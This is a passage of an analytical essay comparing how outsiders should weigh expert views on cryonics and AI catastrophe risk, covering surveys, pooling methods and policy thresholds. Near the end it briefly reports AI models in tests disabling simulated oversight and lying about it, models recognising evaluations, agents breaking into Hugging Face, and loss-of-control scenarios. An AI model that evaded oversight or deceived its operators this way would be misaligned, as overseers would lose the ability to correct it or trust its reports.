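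5. Someone has to be willing to use it. One reader of Hanson's blog argued that providers would have no obligation to revive anyone, because the law treats cryopreservation as a form of burial. Another replied that Alcor, an American provider, promises in its contract to attempt revival once it judges this to be in the member's interest, but doubted that the promise was a strong enough incentive.

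Emulation also raises the question of whether the copy would be the same person. No laboratory can answer that, and neuroscientists have no special authority on it. A commenter on Econlib (2009), for example, couldn't see how he would have any experiences through a simulation of himself.

McKenzie warns against estimating each link separately and multiplying the results, because he thinks the links are strongly correlated. If preservation keeps the information, he expects evidence of this to accumulate and to bring in money, better staff, research on revival and public acceptance. If it doesn't, neuroscience should eventually show this, and the field should shrink.

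Suppose the information has a 40% chance of surviving good preservation. If it survives, each of the other four links has an 80% chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each of those links then has a 44% chance overall. Multiplying the overall chances gives 0.4 × 0.44⁴, or 1.5%. But revival is possible only if the information survives, so the correct calculation is 0.4 × 0.8⁴, or about 16%.

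McKenzie is right about the arithmetic, but the answer depends almost entirely on figures that nobody knows. If each of the last four links has a 50% chance of holding once the information has survived, the overall chance is 2.5%. At 20% each, it is 0.06%.

McKenzie also includes a sixth link, the survival of civilisation, on which he says opinions differ wildly. This link ties cryonics to AI risk, since someone who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone can't also expect to be revived.

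### Official scepticism and missing rebuttals

The Society for Cryobiology, the main scientific society for low-temperature biology, says nobody yet knows how to revive a whole mammal after cryopreservation. It calls storing a body in the hope of revival an act of "speculation or hope, not science". In 1982 it changed its rules so that it could refuse or expel members who froze the dead in anticipation of reviving them.

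The society's members are the best judges of the first link, and their scepticism deserves weight there. But supporters of cryonics agree that nobody can revive a preserved person now, and the society gives no probability that this will change. Its official view is also less independent because its membership rule could exclude the cryobiologists most likely to disagree.

More than 60 scientists took the other side in an open letter, saying there is a credible possibility that the best current methods preserve enough information for eventual revival. The letter shows that the idea has some scientific support, but not how much. As participants in a LessWrong discussion pointed out, creationists and climate sceptics have signed letters too, so it matters how many of the signatories work in a relevant field.

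Biologists' best-known objection to cryonics is that nobody can turn a hamburger back into a cow. According to an essay in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), plenty of biologists will make this sort of point. The comparison holds only if preservation destroys the brain's structure as thoroughly as mincing destroys a cow's, which is what the two sides dispute.

Paul Crowley, a self-described non-expert, looked for detailed criticism of cryonics in *A survey of anti-cryonics writing* (2010). Supporters had written "reams and reams" of technical material, which made him half want to sign up. But he knew that people who deny global warming had also produced thousands of convincing-sounding arguments, so he wanted to see how informed critics responded. He found no detailed technical critique by an expert. More than a decade later, McKenzie said there were still none.

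The lack of a detailed critique is only weak evidence for cryonics, because a biologist has little reason to spend months refuting a practice that involves a few hundred bodies and lies outside the field's official scope. Climate scientists answered their critics at length because governments were listening to those critics. Suppose there was a 20% chance that some expert would have published a detailed critique by 2010 if cryonics had a fatal flaw, and a 5% chance if it didn't. The chance of seeing no critique was then 80% with a fatal flaw and 95% without one. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which would move someone who gave cryonics a 10% chance to just under 12%.

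Hanson called this excuse "We've More Detail Than Critics", and it is no better when supporters of cryonics use it. An outsider can infer from the shortage of rebuttals that the sceptical majority has probably not examined the claim closely. That makes their dismissal weaker evidence, but it isn't a reason to expect revival.

### What neuroscientists think survives

Until recently there were no good figures for what scientists thought about the second link. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They invited people who had published on the physical basis of memory, of whom 33 responded (12.1%), and people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference, of whom 279 responded (7.3%). About three-quarters of the respondents finished the survey, for which they received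 $75 or $20.

The main question concerned aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the brain chemically before cooling it. Respondents had to assume the procedure had gone perfectly on a laboratory animal and estimate the probability that the brain "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median estimate was 41%. Respondents also gave a median probability of 40% that someone could in theory use such a brain to build an emulation with the animal's long-term memory, rising to 62% if researchers had also recorded the animal's brain activity beforehand.

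Few neuroscientists may hold the median view, because the answers had one peak near 10% and another near 75%. McKenzie thinks the low group mostly believe that a brain's structure isn't enough and that scientists would also need recordings of its activity. He finds this very unlikely. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops, and the patients wake up with their memories, so long-term memory can't depend on continuous activity.

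That is a good argument that memory is stored in some stable structure, but it doesn't show which structure, or whether that structure survives chemical fixation as well as it survives an hour of cold. About 70% of respondents agreed that memory lies mainly in the connections between neurons and their strength, but they didn't agree on which features someone would have to read. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, concluded that most studies supported a role for these connections but that conclusive evidence was still missing.

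Knowing more about the subject made little difference to respondents' estimates. The memory specialists gave a lower median than the conference group, 30% against 50%, but there were so few specialists that this could be chance. Respondents' self-rated expertise in memory or in brain preservation had almost no correlation with their answers. Their own estimates correlated strongly (0.76) with what they thought other neuroscientists would say, so many apparently didn't realise how divided their field was.

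### What doctors think about revival

In October 2025 the same three researchers surveyed 334 American doctors through Sermo, an online platform for health professionals. They set quotas for 150 primary care doctors and for specialties such as neurology, intensive care and palliative care, and paid each respondent $28 or $43. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues described a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with scans and biopsies showing that the brain was intact down to the connections between neurons. They asked how likely it was that the brain still held "a significant amount" of the information needed for memory and personality, so that technology might one day revive the patient, however long that took. The doctors' median estimate was 25.5%. The researchers also asked more generally whether preservation could allow some form of revival, which 28% of the doctors found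 plausible and 47% implausible.

Neither survey gives the chance that a real customer will live again, because both questions assumed excellent preservation. McKenzie himself thinks the biggest problem is carrying out the procedure on actual people, who may die alone and lie undiscovered for days, or whose brains a medical examiner may cut into sections. The surveys also left out secure storage and anyone's willingness to pay for revival. The doctors' paper compares their 25.5% with the 22% of patients who survive to hospital admission after resuscitation for a cardiac arrest outside hospital. That comparison is misleading because the 22% was measured in real patients, while the 25.5% is a guess about some of the steps to revival under ideal conditions.

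All three researchers have a stake in the answer. In a preprint of the neuroscientist survey, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose that McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation and that Emil Kendziorra is chief executive and a shareholder of Tomorrow Biostasis, a cryonics provider. CryoDAO, a research association whose board includes Kendziorra, funded them. Zeleznikow-Johnston advises the Brain Preservation Foundation, according to Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds*, and has written a book arguing that people should abolish death.

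Zeleznikow-Johnston is frank about this in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, calling the findings "the kind of results I was hoping for". He has published the questions and raw answers, and invites sceptics to repeat the survey. This guards well against misreporting, but less well against bias in who chose to reply. The neuroscientists knew only that the survey was about memory, but the doctors' invitation mentioned "preservation procedures post declaration of death", which may have attracted people who already liked the idea.

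Doctors who were more familiar with preservation gave somewhat higher estimates, with a correlation of 0.26. As in Field's survey of AI researchers, it isn't clear whether the knowledge or the opinion came first.

Press coverage can also add errors. Gizmodo reported that neurosurgeons gave a median of 72%. In the paper, the medians for all specialties are roughly 20–30%, and Zeleznikow-Johnston describes neurosurgeons as only slightly more optimistic than the rest, so the 72% looks like a mistake.

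### What experiments on preserved brains have shown

Experiments are starting to test parts of the chain directly. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation has kept the wiring of whole animal brains intact, with fine structure still clear under an electron microscope. But the researchers could begin while the animals were alive under deep anaesthesia. With people, the law requires providers to wait until the heart has stopped and a doctor has declared death. During that delay clots can form and cells start to break down, so the animal results probably overstate how well customers' brains are preserved.

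In 2025 Alexander German and colleagues reported that they had vitrified and rewarmed slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. The slices regained electrical signalling and the ability to strengthen their connections, which most neuroscientists think is involved in learning. This is stronger evidence than an image of well-preserved dead tissue, because the tissue worked again. But a human brain is far harder to cool and rewarm evenly than a thin slice, and the experiment did not test whether a particular memory had survived.

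Other researchers have used electron microscope images of a preserved fruit fly brain to build a computer model that partly reproduced the fly's feeding behaviour. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that feeding is instinctive rather than learned. They also describe how the small spines through which neurons receive signals disappear from mature hippocampal cells in the cold, then return in the same places when the cells warm up. This suggests that the record of where the spines belong is stored somewhere else, which is a problem for anyone who expects to read memories from a picture of the connections. It perhaps also suggests that a damaged brain could hold more information than it seems to.

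### Hanson's own contrarian belief

In 2009, while Hanson was pressing Yudkowsky to explain why AI experts disagreed with Yudkowsky, another participant asked why most academic biologists disagreed with Hanson about cryonics. The participant thought most biologists had never considered cryonics or assumed it was a science-fiction cult. Hanson believed these experts were wrong, so he had to accept that academics could be wrong about something they had barely considered. The participant thought most academic "disagreement" with Yudkowsky also came from people who had barely considered the subject.

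Hanson agreed that cryonics was a good case for working out what an outsider should think, given what an outsider can see. But he said the important question was how outside observers, or contrarians who doubt themselves, can tell when a contrarian is right. The participant suggested that outsiders use credentials and affiliations to decide whom to listen to, and then assess the arguments. Hanson thought most people couldn't work through the details.

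This answer is consistent but incomplete. Hanson can believe in cryonics because of things he knows and still accept that strangers should start out doubtful. But he had asked Yudkowsky to explain why informed people weren't persuaded, so he needed to explain the same thing about cryonics. He had found "They haven't thought about it" inadequate when Yudkowsky said it. Another participant suggested that people sign up for cryonics mainly to signal that they are clever, important and rich, and noted that Hanson liked such explanations of other people's behaviour.

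Bryan Caplan, an economist and close friend of Hanson's, argued the point more forcefully on Econlib that November. He offered Hanson a bet on whether readings from Hanson would change Caplan's beliefs, and predicted that Hanson would refuse. Caplan thought they disagreed because of their priors, the beliefs each held before looking at the evidence, and not because either knew more science. He argued that Hanson's own research on disagreement therefore implied that Hanson should take seriously how ridiculous his position sounded to many people, and become much less confident in his priors.

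Caplan was right that Hanson couldn't exempt himself. But how ridiculous something sounds depends on who is listening, and if Caplan's priors had no better basis than Hanson's, both were supposed to revise their views. One commenter objected that the relevant science was computational neuroscience, not physics. If so, neither economist was a specialist, and today's survey of neuroscientists is a better guide than either man's first reaction. The neuroscientists were divided, which justifies neither confidence in preservation nor ridicule of it.

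### The correct contrarian cluster

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from such cases. He suspected that people who hold one contrarian view are more likely to hold others, and that a smaller group of them are contrarian because they reason well. He called the beliefs this group shares the "correct contrarian cluster". If outsiders could identify the group by its answers to questions where the truth was already certain, they could see what its members thought about uncertain ones.

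He proposed polling 10,000 intellectuals on a long list of contrarian views. He would use three answers as anchors: atheism, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (on which every possible outcome of a quantum event really happens), and the rejection of philosophical zombies (imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness). If people who gave all three answers were unusually likely to believe in, say, cold fusion, he would look into it more seriously. He thought people already did something like this informally when they noticed that many clever-seeming people gave cryonics better odds than most people did. He didn't use cryonics as an anchor because it depends on guesses about society and on values as well as on science.

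The idea is sensible in principle, since track records work similarly, but it depends heavily on the anchors. One reader asked how someone who couldn't follow the mathematics could be certain of many-worlds when physicists who could follow it disagreed. Yudkowsky answered that an anchor only has to be true, not obvious, but that doesn't help anyone deciding whether to trust the method. Another reader, who had studied interpretations of quantum theory for years, thought Yudkowsky was the one who was badly informed.

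Beliefs can also cluster because friends share them. A view that looks contrarian to the public may be the normal one in an economics department or on a website. Yudkowsky accepted that if nearly all contrarian views were this kind of conformity, there would be no general contrarian factor. Hanson suggested recording who knew whom as well as what each person believed. Without that information, an overlap between people who favour cryonics and people who fear AI might show only that both groups read LessWrong.

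Some people go further and use support for cryonics as a test of good judgement. Yudkowsky (2010) writes in *Normal Cryonics* that anyone who can afford children but doesn't sign them up for cryonics is "a lousy parent". People also sometimes reject a rule for trusting experts because it would have led people to dismiss cryonics. These arguments are circular unless something else has already shown that cryonics is sound.

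Suppose half of all contrarians judge well and half just enjoy rejecting standard views. The good judges accept cryonics 80% of the time if it is sound and 20% of the time if it isn't. The others accept it 40% of the time either way. A listener who is 80% sure that cryonics is sound should conclude that a supporter has a 63% chance of being a good judge. A listener who gives cryonics a 10% chance of being sound should put that figure at 39%. A listener who gives it a one in three chance learns nothing about a person's judgement from their support. So the first two listeners each put more trust in people who agree with them, without learning anything about whether cryonics is sound.

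The 2009 argument against Hanson avoided this problem because he already accepted cryonics, so it tested whether his beliefs were consistent. It doesn't help someone who thinks the biologists are right. For the same reason, cryonics can't show which of the five standards gives true answers, but it can show whether people apply a standard the same way when they like its answer less.

### The five standards side by side

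| Standard | AI risk claim | Cryonics claim |
|---|---|---|
| Academic consensus | Concern is respectable, but there is no agreement on the size of the risk | Nobody can revive anyone now, and there is no agreement on whether a well-preserved brain keeps its memories |
| Domain experts | Medians from 10% among conference authors to 25% among safety leaders | 41% for some memories surviving ideal preservation, with no expert figure for the whole chain |
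| Forecasters | 0.38% for extinction by 2100 among superforecasters, who underestimated AI progress | No record on anything similar |
| Own judgement of the arguments | Detailed cases on both sides | A detailed case on one side, mostly short objections on the other |
| A mixture | Start from the forecasters and adjust for arguments that survive criticism | Start from the neuroscientists' figure and multiply by guesses about the other links |

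People who defer to academic consensus tend to read more into it on cryonics than on AI. The Society for Cryobiology's view that cryonics isn't science is easy to mistake for a finding that revival is impossible. The lack of an established theory of AI catastrophe doesn't show that catastrophe can't happen, and few people would think it does. Applied evenly, this standard gives an outsider no reason to be confident that either is impossible, and little help in deciding whether the probability is 1% or 20%.

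Domain experts can judge only part of the case for either AI risk or cryonics. Machine-learning researchers know present systems and neuroscientists know memory, but both claims also depend on future technology and on what institutions will do. A person who says that experts take AI risk seriously but laugh at cryonics may be comparing AI specialists with biologists who have never looked into preservation. The neuroscientists' 41% covers only one of the steps needed for revival, so the fact that it is higher than the AI researchers' 10% doesn't mean revival is more likely than an AI catastrophe.

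Good forecasters can offer little beyond an outside view, which depends on what they compare cryonics with. Every earlier attempt to defeat death has failed, but some medical feats that once looked impossible, such as restarting a stopped heart, have succeeded. Predicting no change beat most individual forecasters in the FRI's tournament. It has also been right about revival every year so far, but it would have been right whether revival was impossible or 100 years away.

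Someone who judges cryonics by the arguments alone will probably find it more persuasive than their neighbours do, because its supporters have done most of the writing. Crowley's comparison with climate denial is the right warning here. Judging by the arguments alone is somewhat safer on AI, where Narayanan and Kapoor, among others, have argued in detail against the prevailing fears. Anyone who trusts their own reading on one claim but demands deference on the other has to justify it with a difference of this kind.

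The mixed policy gives the most honest answer on cryonics, but it is imprecise. Starting from 40% for the information and allowing 20% to 80% for each of the other links gives the range calculated above, 0.06% to 16%, where the top is about 250 times the bottom. On AI, the safety leaders' median (25%) is about 200 times that of the sceptics in the FRI's adversarial collaboration (0.12%). On both questions, well-informed people can disagree by a factor of 200 or more without anyone making an obvious mistake.

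### Where the two claims differ

If cryonics fails, the person who chose it bears most of the loss, and their family bears most of the rest. Hanson's wife Peggy regarded his plan as "cosmic selfishness", as Caplan recounted on Econlib. Caplan thought she would be plainly wrong if cryonics gave her husband a 5% chance of ten more healthy years. But if it gave a 5% chance of a computer simulation of him and only a one-in-a-million chance of reviving the man himself, Caplan thought the money and distress would be an undue burden on the family. A mistake about AI could harm billions of people who had no part in the decision. This difference affects how sure anyone should be before acting, but not how likely either claim is to be true.

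Mistakes in cryonics could do more harm if doctors took part before death. In the physicians' survey, 71% thought the law should allow doctors to prescribe a dying patient an anticoagulant, which carries a small risk of bleeding, to improve later preservation. Only 44% thought it should be legal to begin preservation on an unconscious patient who had chosen assisted dying while the patient's heart was still beating, and 29% opposed it. The doctors were apparently more cautious where a mistake would be harder to undo.

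Specialists have studied the AI risk claim more closely than the case for cryonics, although many machine-learning researchers still know little about AI risk. The subject now has a research field, repeated surveys and well-informed critics, some with no obvious stake in the answer. Most of the detailed work on cryonics comes from people who provide it or hope to use it, so the average biologist's dismissal and the average preservation specialist's enthusiasm are both weak evidence. An independent repeat of the two surveys would help an outsider more than another essay from either side.

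Future evidence should be easier to gather for cryonics than for AI risk, because researchers can test cryonics on animals without endangering anyone else. Zeleznikow-Johnston hopes to see a revived mouse run a maze that it learned before preservation, and says he would even welcome proof that preservation can't work. Recovering a specific memory from a preserved brain would be strong evidence for the second link long before anyone could revive a person, and repeated failure with good methods would count against it. The wait may be long, since the median neuroscientist expected someone to emulate a mouse by about 2065 and a human by about 2125.

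Zeleznikow-Johnston and McKenzie predict that scientists will become more favourable to preservation. Asking scientists the same questions again within a decade would test that prediction, though a rise in support would mean more if it followed successful experiments than if it followed publicity. Researchers can also test how present AI systems behave under supervision. But no experiment comparable to the one on the mouse would show whether people could keep control of a system much more capable than themselves, unless they could already contain it.

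## What should a person or a government do when the guides conflict?

Governments have to decide whether to fund safety tests or restrict AI training long before anyone could run such an experiment. If they consult several guides, they will get several answers. They could combine these answers, but different ways of doing so give very different results.

### Five estimates, three answers

Suppose five advisers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, about as wide a spread as the one among real experts and forecasters. The arithmetic mean is 15.2%. The median, the middle estimate, is 5%. A third method multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root, which gives the geometric mean of the odds:

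(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/4 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.042, or a probability of 4.0%

The arithmetic mean suits a listener who thinks one adviser is right but has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance is half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. But the arithmetic mean barely changes when a low estimate gets even lower. If the most optimistic of the five advisers lowered their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 15.22% to 15.20%, while the geometric mean would fall from 4.0% to about 1.65%.

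The geometric mean treats the five estimates as imperfect readings of the same evidence. It also gives the same result whether the listener combines the estimates before or after new evidence arrives. If a discovery tripled every adviser's odds, the pooled figure would be 11.2% either way. With the arithmetic mean, it would be 35% if the listener combined the estimates before the discovery and 27% if they did so afterwards. But if one adviser says exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the others think.

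Taking the median assumes that the adviser in the middle is a good guide. The median stays at 5% even if the most worried adviser goes from 50% to 99%, so it protects against cranks. But it depends heavily on who is asked, since adding two advisers who say 20% would raise it to 20%.

The geometric mean has been slightly more accurate than the other two methods on questions whose answers are now known. This was true when Satopää and colleagues (2014) pooled forecasts from 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and again in a comparison of about 850 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. That is a reason to prefer it for ordinary forecasts, but none of those questions was much like human extinction.

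The choice between geometric and simple means also affects published estimates of AI risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, and argued that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader thought the geometric mean was an understandable default but that the essay was far too confident in it. A participant who favoured the geometric mean agreed that there was a reasonable case for simple means.

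Bates also argued that the risk is probably below 3%. Even if that is right, the overall chance of catastrophe could be much higher, and a government should plan for that overall chance. For example, if there is a three in four chance that the risk is 1% and a one in four chance that it is 40%, the risk is most likely 1%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is nearly 11%.

Giving the better experts more weight makes the choice harder. The table shows what happens if the listener counts some advisers three times.

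| Method | Equal weights | Two most worried count triple | Two least worried count triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 15.2% | 24.0% | 8.7% |
| Median | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 11.2% | 1.3% |

If safety researchers are the most worried advisers and forecasters the least, choosing how much weight to give each group means deciding who is expert, which pooling their judgements was supposed to avoid. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, recommends testing experts on questions with known answers and weighting them by their scores. That would be fairer than going by reputation, but somebody would still have to show that experts who do well on the test questions are also better at judging the risk of catastrophe.

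### One number to publish and one to act on

Pooling estimates also goes wrong when the advisers have already pooled theirs with each other's. Suppose four researchers study the case for AI risk one after another. The first arrives at 40% and announces it. The other three each arrive at 10%, but each averages that with the figures already announced, and so announces 25%. An outsider who averages the four announcements gets about 29%, while the average of the researchers' own estimates is only 17.5%. The first researcher's estimate has a weight of 62.5% in the outsider's figure, when it should have 25%.

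Lewis's practice of keeping two numbers prevents this, because people publish the estimate they reach from their own reading of the arguments but act on the combined estimate. The four researchers would publish 40%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and all of them would act on the average, 17.5%. The first researcher could keep arguing for 40% without disregarding the other three's judgement when deciding what to do.

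A survey could ask for both numbers, and the gap between them would show how much of a field's opinion is deference. The first numbers would still share some errors. Some people, such as the doctoral researcher whose view keeps changing, also have no stable first number to publish.

In the comments on that researcher's essay, *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a reader suggested that the opposing experts should first identify the claims on which they would change their minds. The researcher replied that people will still have to make decisions if the experts never manage this, or even if no numbers turn out to be usable.

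### When a small chance is enough

Most decisions don't need an exact probability. It is enough to know whether the probability is above the level at which a precaution pays for itself:

threshold = cost of the precaution ÷ (loss × share of the loss it would prevent)

Suppose the catastrophe the five advisers have in mind would cost $100 billion, and a programme of independent safety tests would prevent one in ten such catastrophes. If the programme costs $200 million, the threshold probability is $200 million divided by $10 billion (a tenth of $100 billion), or 2%. With equal weights, all three pooling methods give a probability above 2%, so the government doesn't have to choose between them. It should pay for the programme even though a catastrophe is probably not coming. If the programme costs $1 billion, the threshold rises to 10%, and only the arithmetic mean is high enough to justify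 it.

A low threshold doesn't justify every precaution. A government that believed the first adviser's 0.1% should pay no more than $10 million for these tests, while one that believed the fifth adviser's 50% could pay up to $5 billion. The same reasoning applies to individuals. Writing to an elected representative takes an evening, so it requires much less confidence in the danger than leaving a medical degree to work on AI safety.

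A minister who decides there is nothing to act on because the five estimates differ so much is treating disagreement as if it were an estimate close to zero. Disagreement would be evidence of safety only if experts disagreed more often about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones, and nobody has shown that they do. It isn't evidence of danger either. Three of the five advisers put the chance above the 2% threshold, and the minister would need a reason to set all three aside.

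### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the advisers' figures, on which all this depends, mean very little. A car insurer can justify a probability from records of similar drivers, but there are no records of events similar to AI extinction. Astronomers can justify a probability for large asteroid impacts that nobody has ever seen, because they have observed thousands of small ones and know how size relates to frequency. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming it would match the human brain's, but those estimates don't address whether people would lose control of it.

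Forecasters who have neither records of past cases nor a theory can only ask people to trust their judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster whose probabilities are always exactly right and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart would take about 100 million scored forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Under the first rule's formula, detecting a forecaster who never went below 10% would still take roughly 10,000. By mid-2025, the FRI had scored 38 questions from its tournament.

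They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it. One popular scoring rule infinitely penalizes anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster has an incentive to report the top of their range. Now that the tournament's medians are public, later forecasters may start from those.

They argue that a government should be able to explain its reasons to the people whose freedom it limits, such as those who would benefit from openly released AI models, and that a guess isn't an explanation. They therefore think governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They don't object to forecasting AI milestones, where forecasters can prove their skill.

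Narayanan and Kapoor went further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which predicts slow, controllable change. That is itself a forecast, and someone can accept their earlier argument about probabilities without believing it. Both then helped with the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. The report states that it doesn't necessarily represent any contributor's views, so their involvement doesn't show that they changed their minds.

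Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events are useful and can inform policy. Hickman works for Metaculus, which collects such forecasts. According to an automatic summary of the piece, one benefit is that people can track who has been consistently right about AI progress. That is a good reason to publish forecasts of AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept, but it doesn't help with forecasts of extinction.

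A reader who commented on their essay made a stronger objection, that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would increase it. A government also can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. If it turns down the $200 million programme in the example, it is acting as if the chance were below 2%.

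A lack of data doesn't favour a low estimate either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a projection from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for current AI, not the future systems people worry about. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* proposes dismissing long-range forecasts made with low confidence and concentrating on harms that people can already see. Those harms deserve attention anyway, but a government that dismisses a forecast is left with whatever it believed before, which may be even less well supported.

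Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey median of 10% can't justify a burdensome restriction by itself. Their case for leaving AI development unrestricted is weaker. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. Many people share that political principle, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

### Policies for both sides

The same reader proposed a second test to go with theirs, so that policies should do more good than harm both if the risk is negligible and if it is high. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend any policy, but several measures they describe seem to pass both. Reporting AI incidents gives everyone better evidence. Strengthening power grids and other critical infrastructure helps against human attackers too. Independent testing finds ordinary faults as well as dangerous abilities. A halt to AI training fails the first test because it would give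 up large benefits to prevent a danger that might not exist.

Governments could also agree on conditional rules, under which stricter measures apply once a system shows a specified ability. People who expect disaster and people who expect AI to stay manageable can both accept such a rule, because only the first group expects it to take effect. But these abilities are hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now often recognise when someone is testing them, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed. Conditional rules may need tests that models don't recognise.

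### Tiny chances of enormous losses

An awkward consequence of the threshold formula is that a large enough loss pushes the threshold almost to zero, so any precaution seems worth taking. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell outweighs everything else. They think similar reasoning strongly influences the AI safety community, some of whose members count every future life that extinction would prevent as part of the loss.

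A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to an expected loss of eight lives, which justifies some care but not reorganising society. Including 100 billion billion future lives raises the expected loss to 100 billion, which outweighs almost everything else a government does. The trouble comes from multiplying an almost unlimited loss by a probability that nobody can check. At that scale, a precaution's side effects matter just as much. If a pause in one country had a one-in-a-billion chance of handing the technology to somebody more reckless, the same calculation could equally be used to rule out the pause.

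A government can reasonably ignore probabilities that small unless there is specific evidence for them, and leave out losses that it can't put any limit on. But most of the estimates in the AI dispute aren't that small. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 260, which for 8 billion people is an expected loss of about 30 million lives. People routinely take precautions against smaller chances. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that even 0.38% may be a vast overestimate. If it is too high by a factor of a million, the comparison with Pascal is fair, but they haven't shown that the estimate is that far off.

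### How an official review states the disagreement

When experts disagree, an official review can state the conflicting views and explain what divides them instead of averaging them. Bengio and colleagues do this for loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think this is implausible because they expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think that even extinction is plausible. The report traces the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

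It then examines the evidence on each point, including laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. It concludes that systems at the time couldn't yet combine such abilities over long periods in the real world. Its evidence ends in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

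This is more useful to a government than an average, because the government can act on one part of the dispute without settling the others. It is hard to find out whether an advanced system would try to resist its operators, but a government can already decide which systems may run a power grid or move money without a person's approval. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

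This approach is weak because a reader can't tell whether "some experts" means 5% of them or 60%, or how many have studied the question. The summary also contrasts experts who find loss of control implausible with experts who think it likely enough to merit attention, given how severe it could be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could hold both views, because the first is about how likely the event is and the second is about whether that is likely enough to act on. Asking experts how likely they think loss of control is, and separately how likely it would have to be to merit action, would show how much of their disagreement is about AI itself.

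### Duties for those who make the claims

Navaie's proposal, published in July 2026, would give researchers eight duties to meet before anyone relies on their claims. It mainly covers claims that a system or method is safe. Under the proposal, people would examine these claims as if they were false. Researchers would have to publish their plans, data and failed results, match the strength of each claim to the evidence, let independent teams try to break their results, list what they don't know, and state what decisions the results can and can't support. More duties would apply as the stakes rise. Someone exploring an early idea would mostly have to label guesses as guesses, while nearly all eight duties would apply to a claim used to justify releasing a system.

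The main gap seems to be independent checking. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Only one person judged the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The proposal is also untested, as its author acknowledges.

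These checks would give outsiders a visible sign of quality. Few people can follow a technical argument that an AI system won't deceive its operators, but anyone can find out whether a rival team tried to refute it. Navaie claims only that the checks would let other people examine and challenge a safety claim, not that they would prove a system safe. If only one company accepted hostile checks, it would fall behind its competitors, so the proposal relies on conferences, funders and regulators to require them. For example, funders could spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on teams that try to refute prominent claims, and the claims to be checked could be chosen by lottery.

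Navaie's proposal and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay both put the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor want those who warn of extinction to justify their figures before a government restricts anyone, while Navaie wants those who call a system safe to justify that before anyone relies on it. When neither side can meet its burden, Narayanan and Kapoor's rule lets development continue and Navaie's holds up a release. The strictest level of Navaie's scheme also covers claims used to justify government decisions. If the scheme applied to forecasts, a 10% estimate used to justify a pause would face much the same demands as a company's assurance of safety, and at present it would probably fail most of them.
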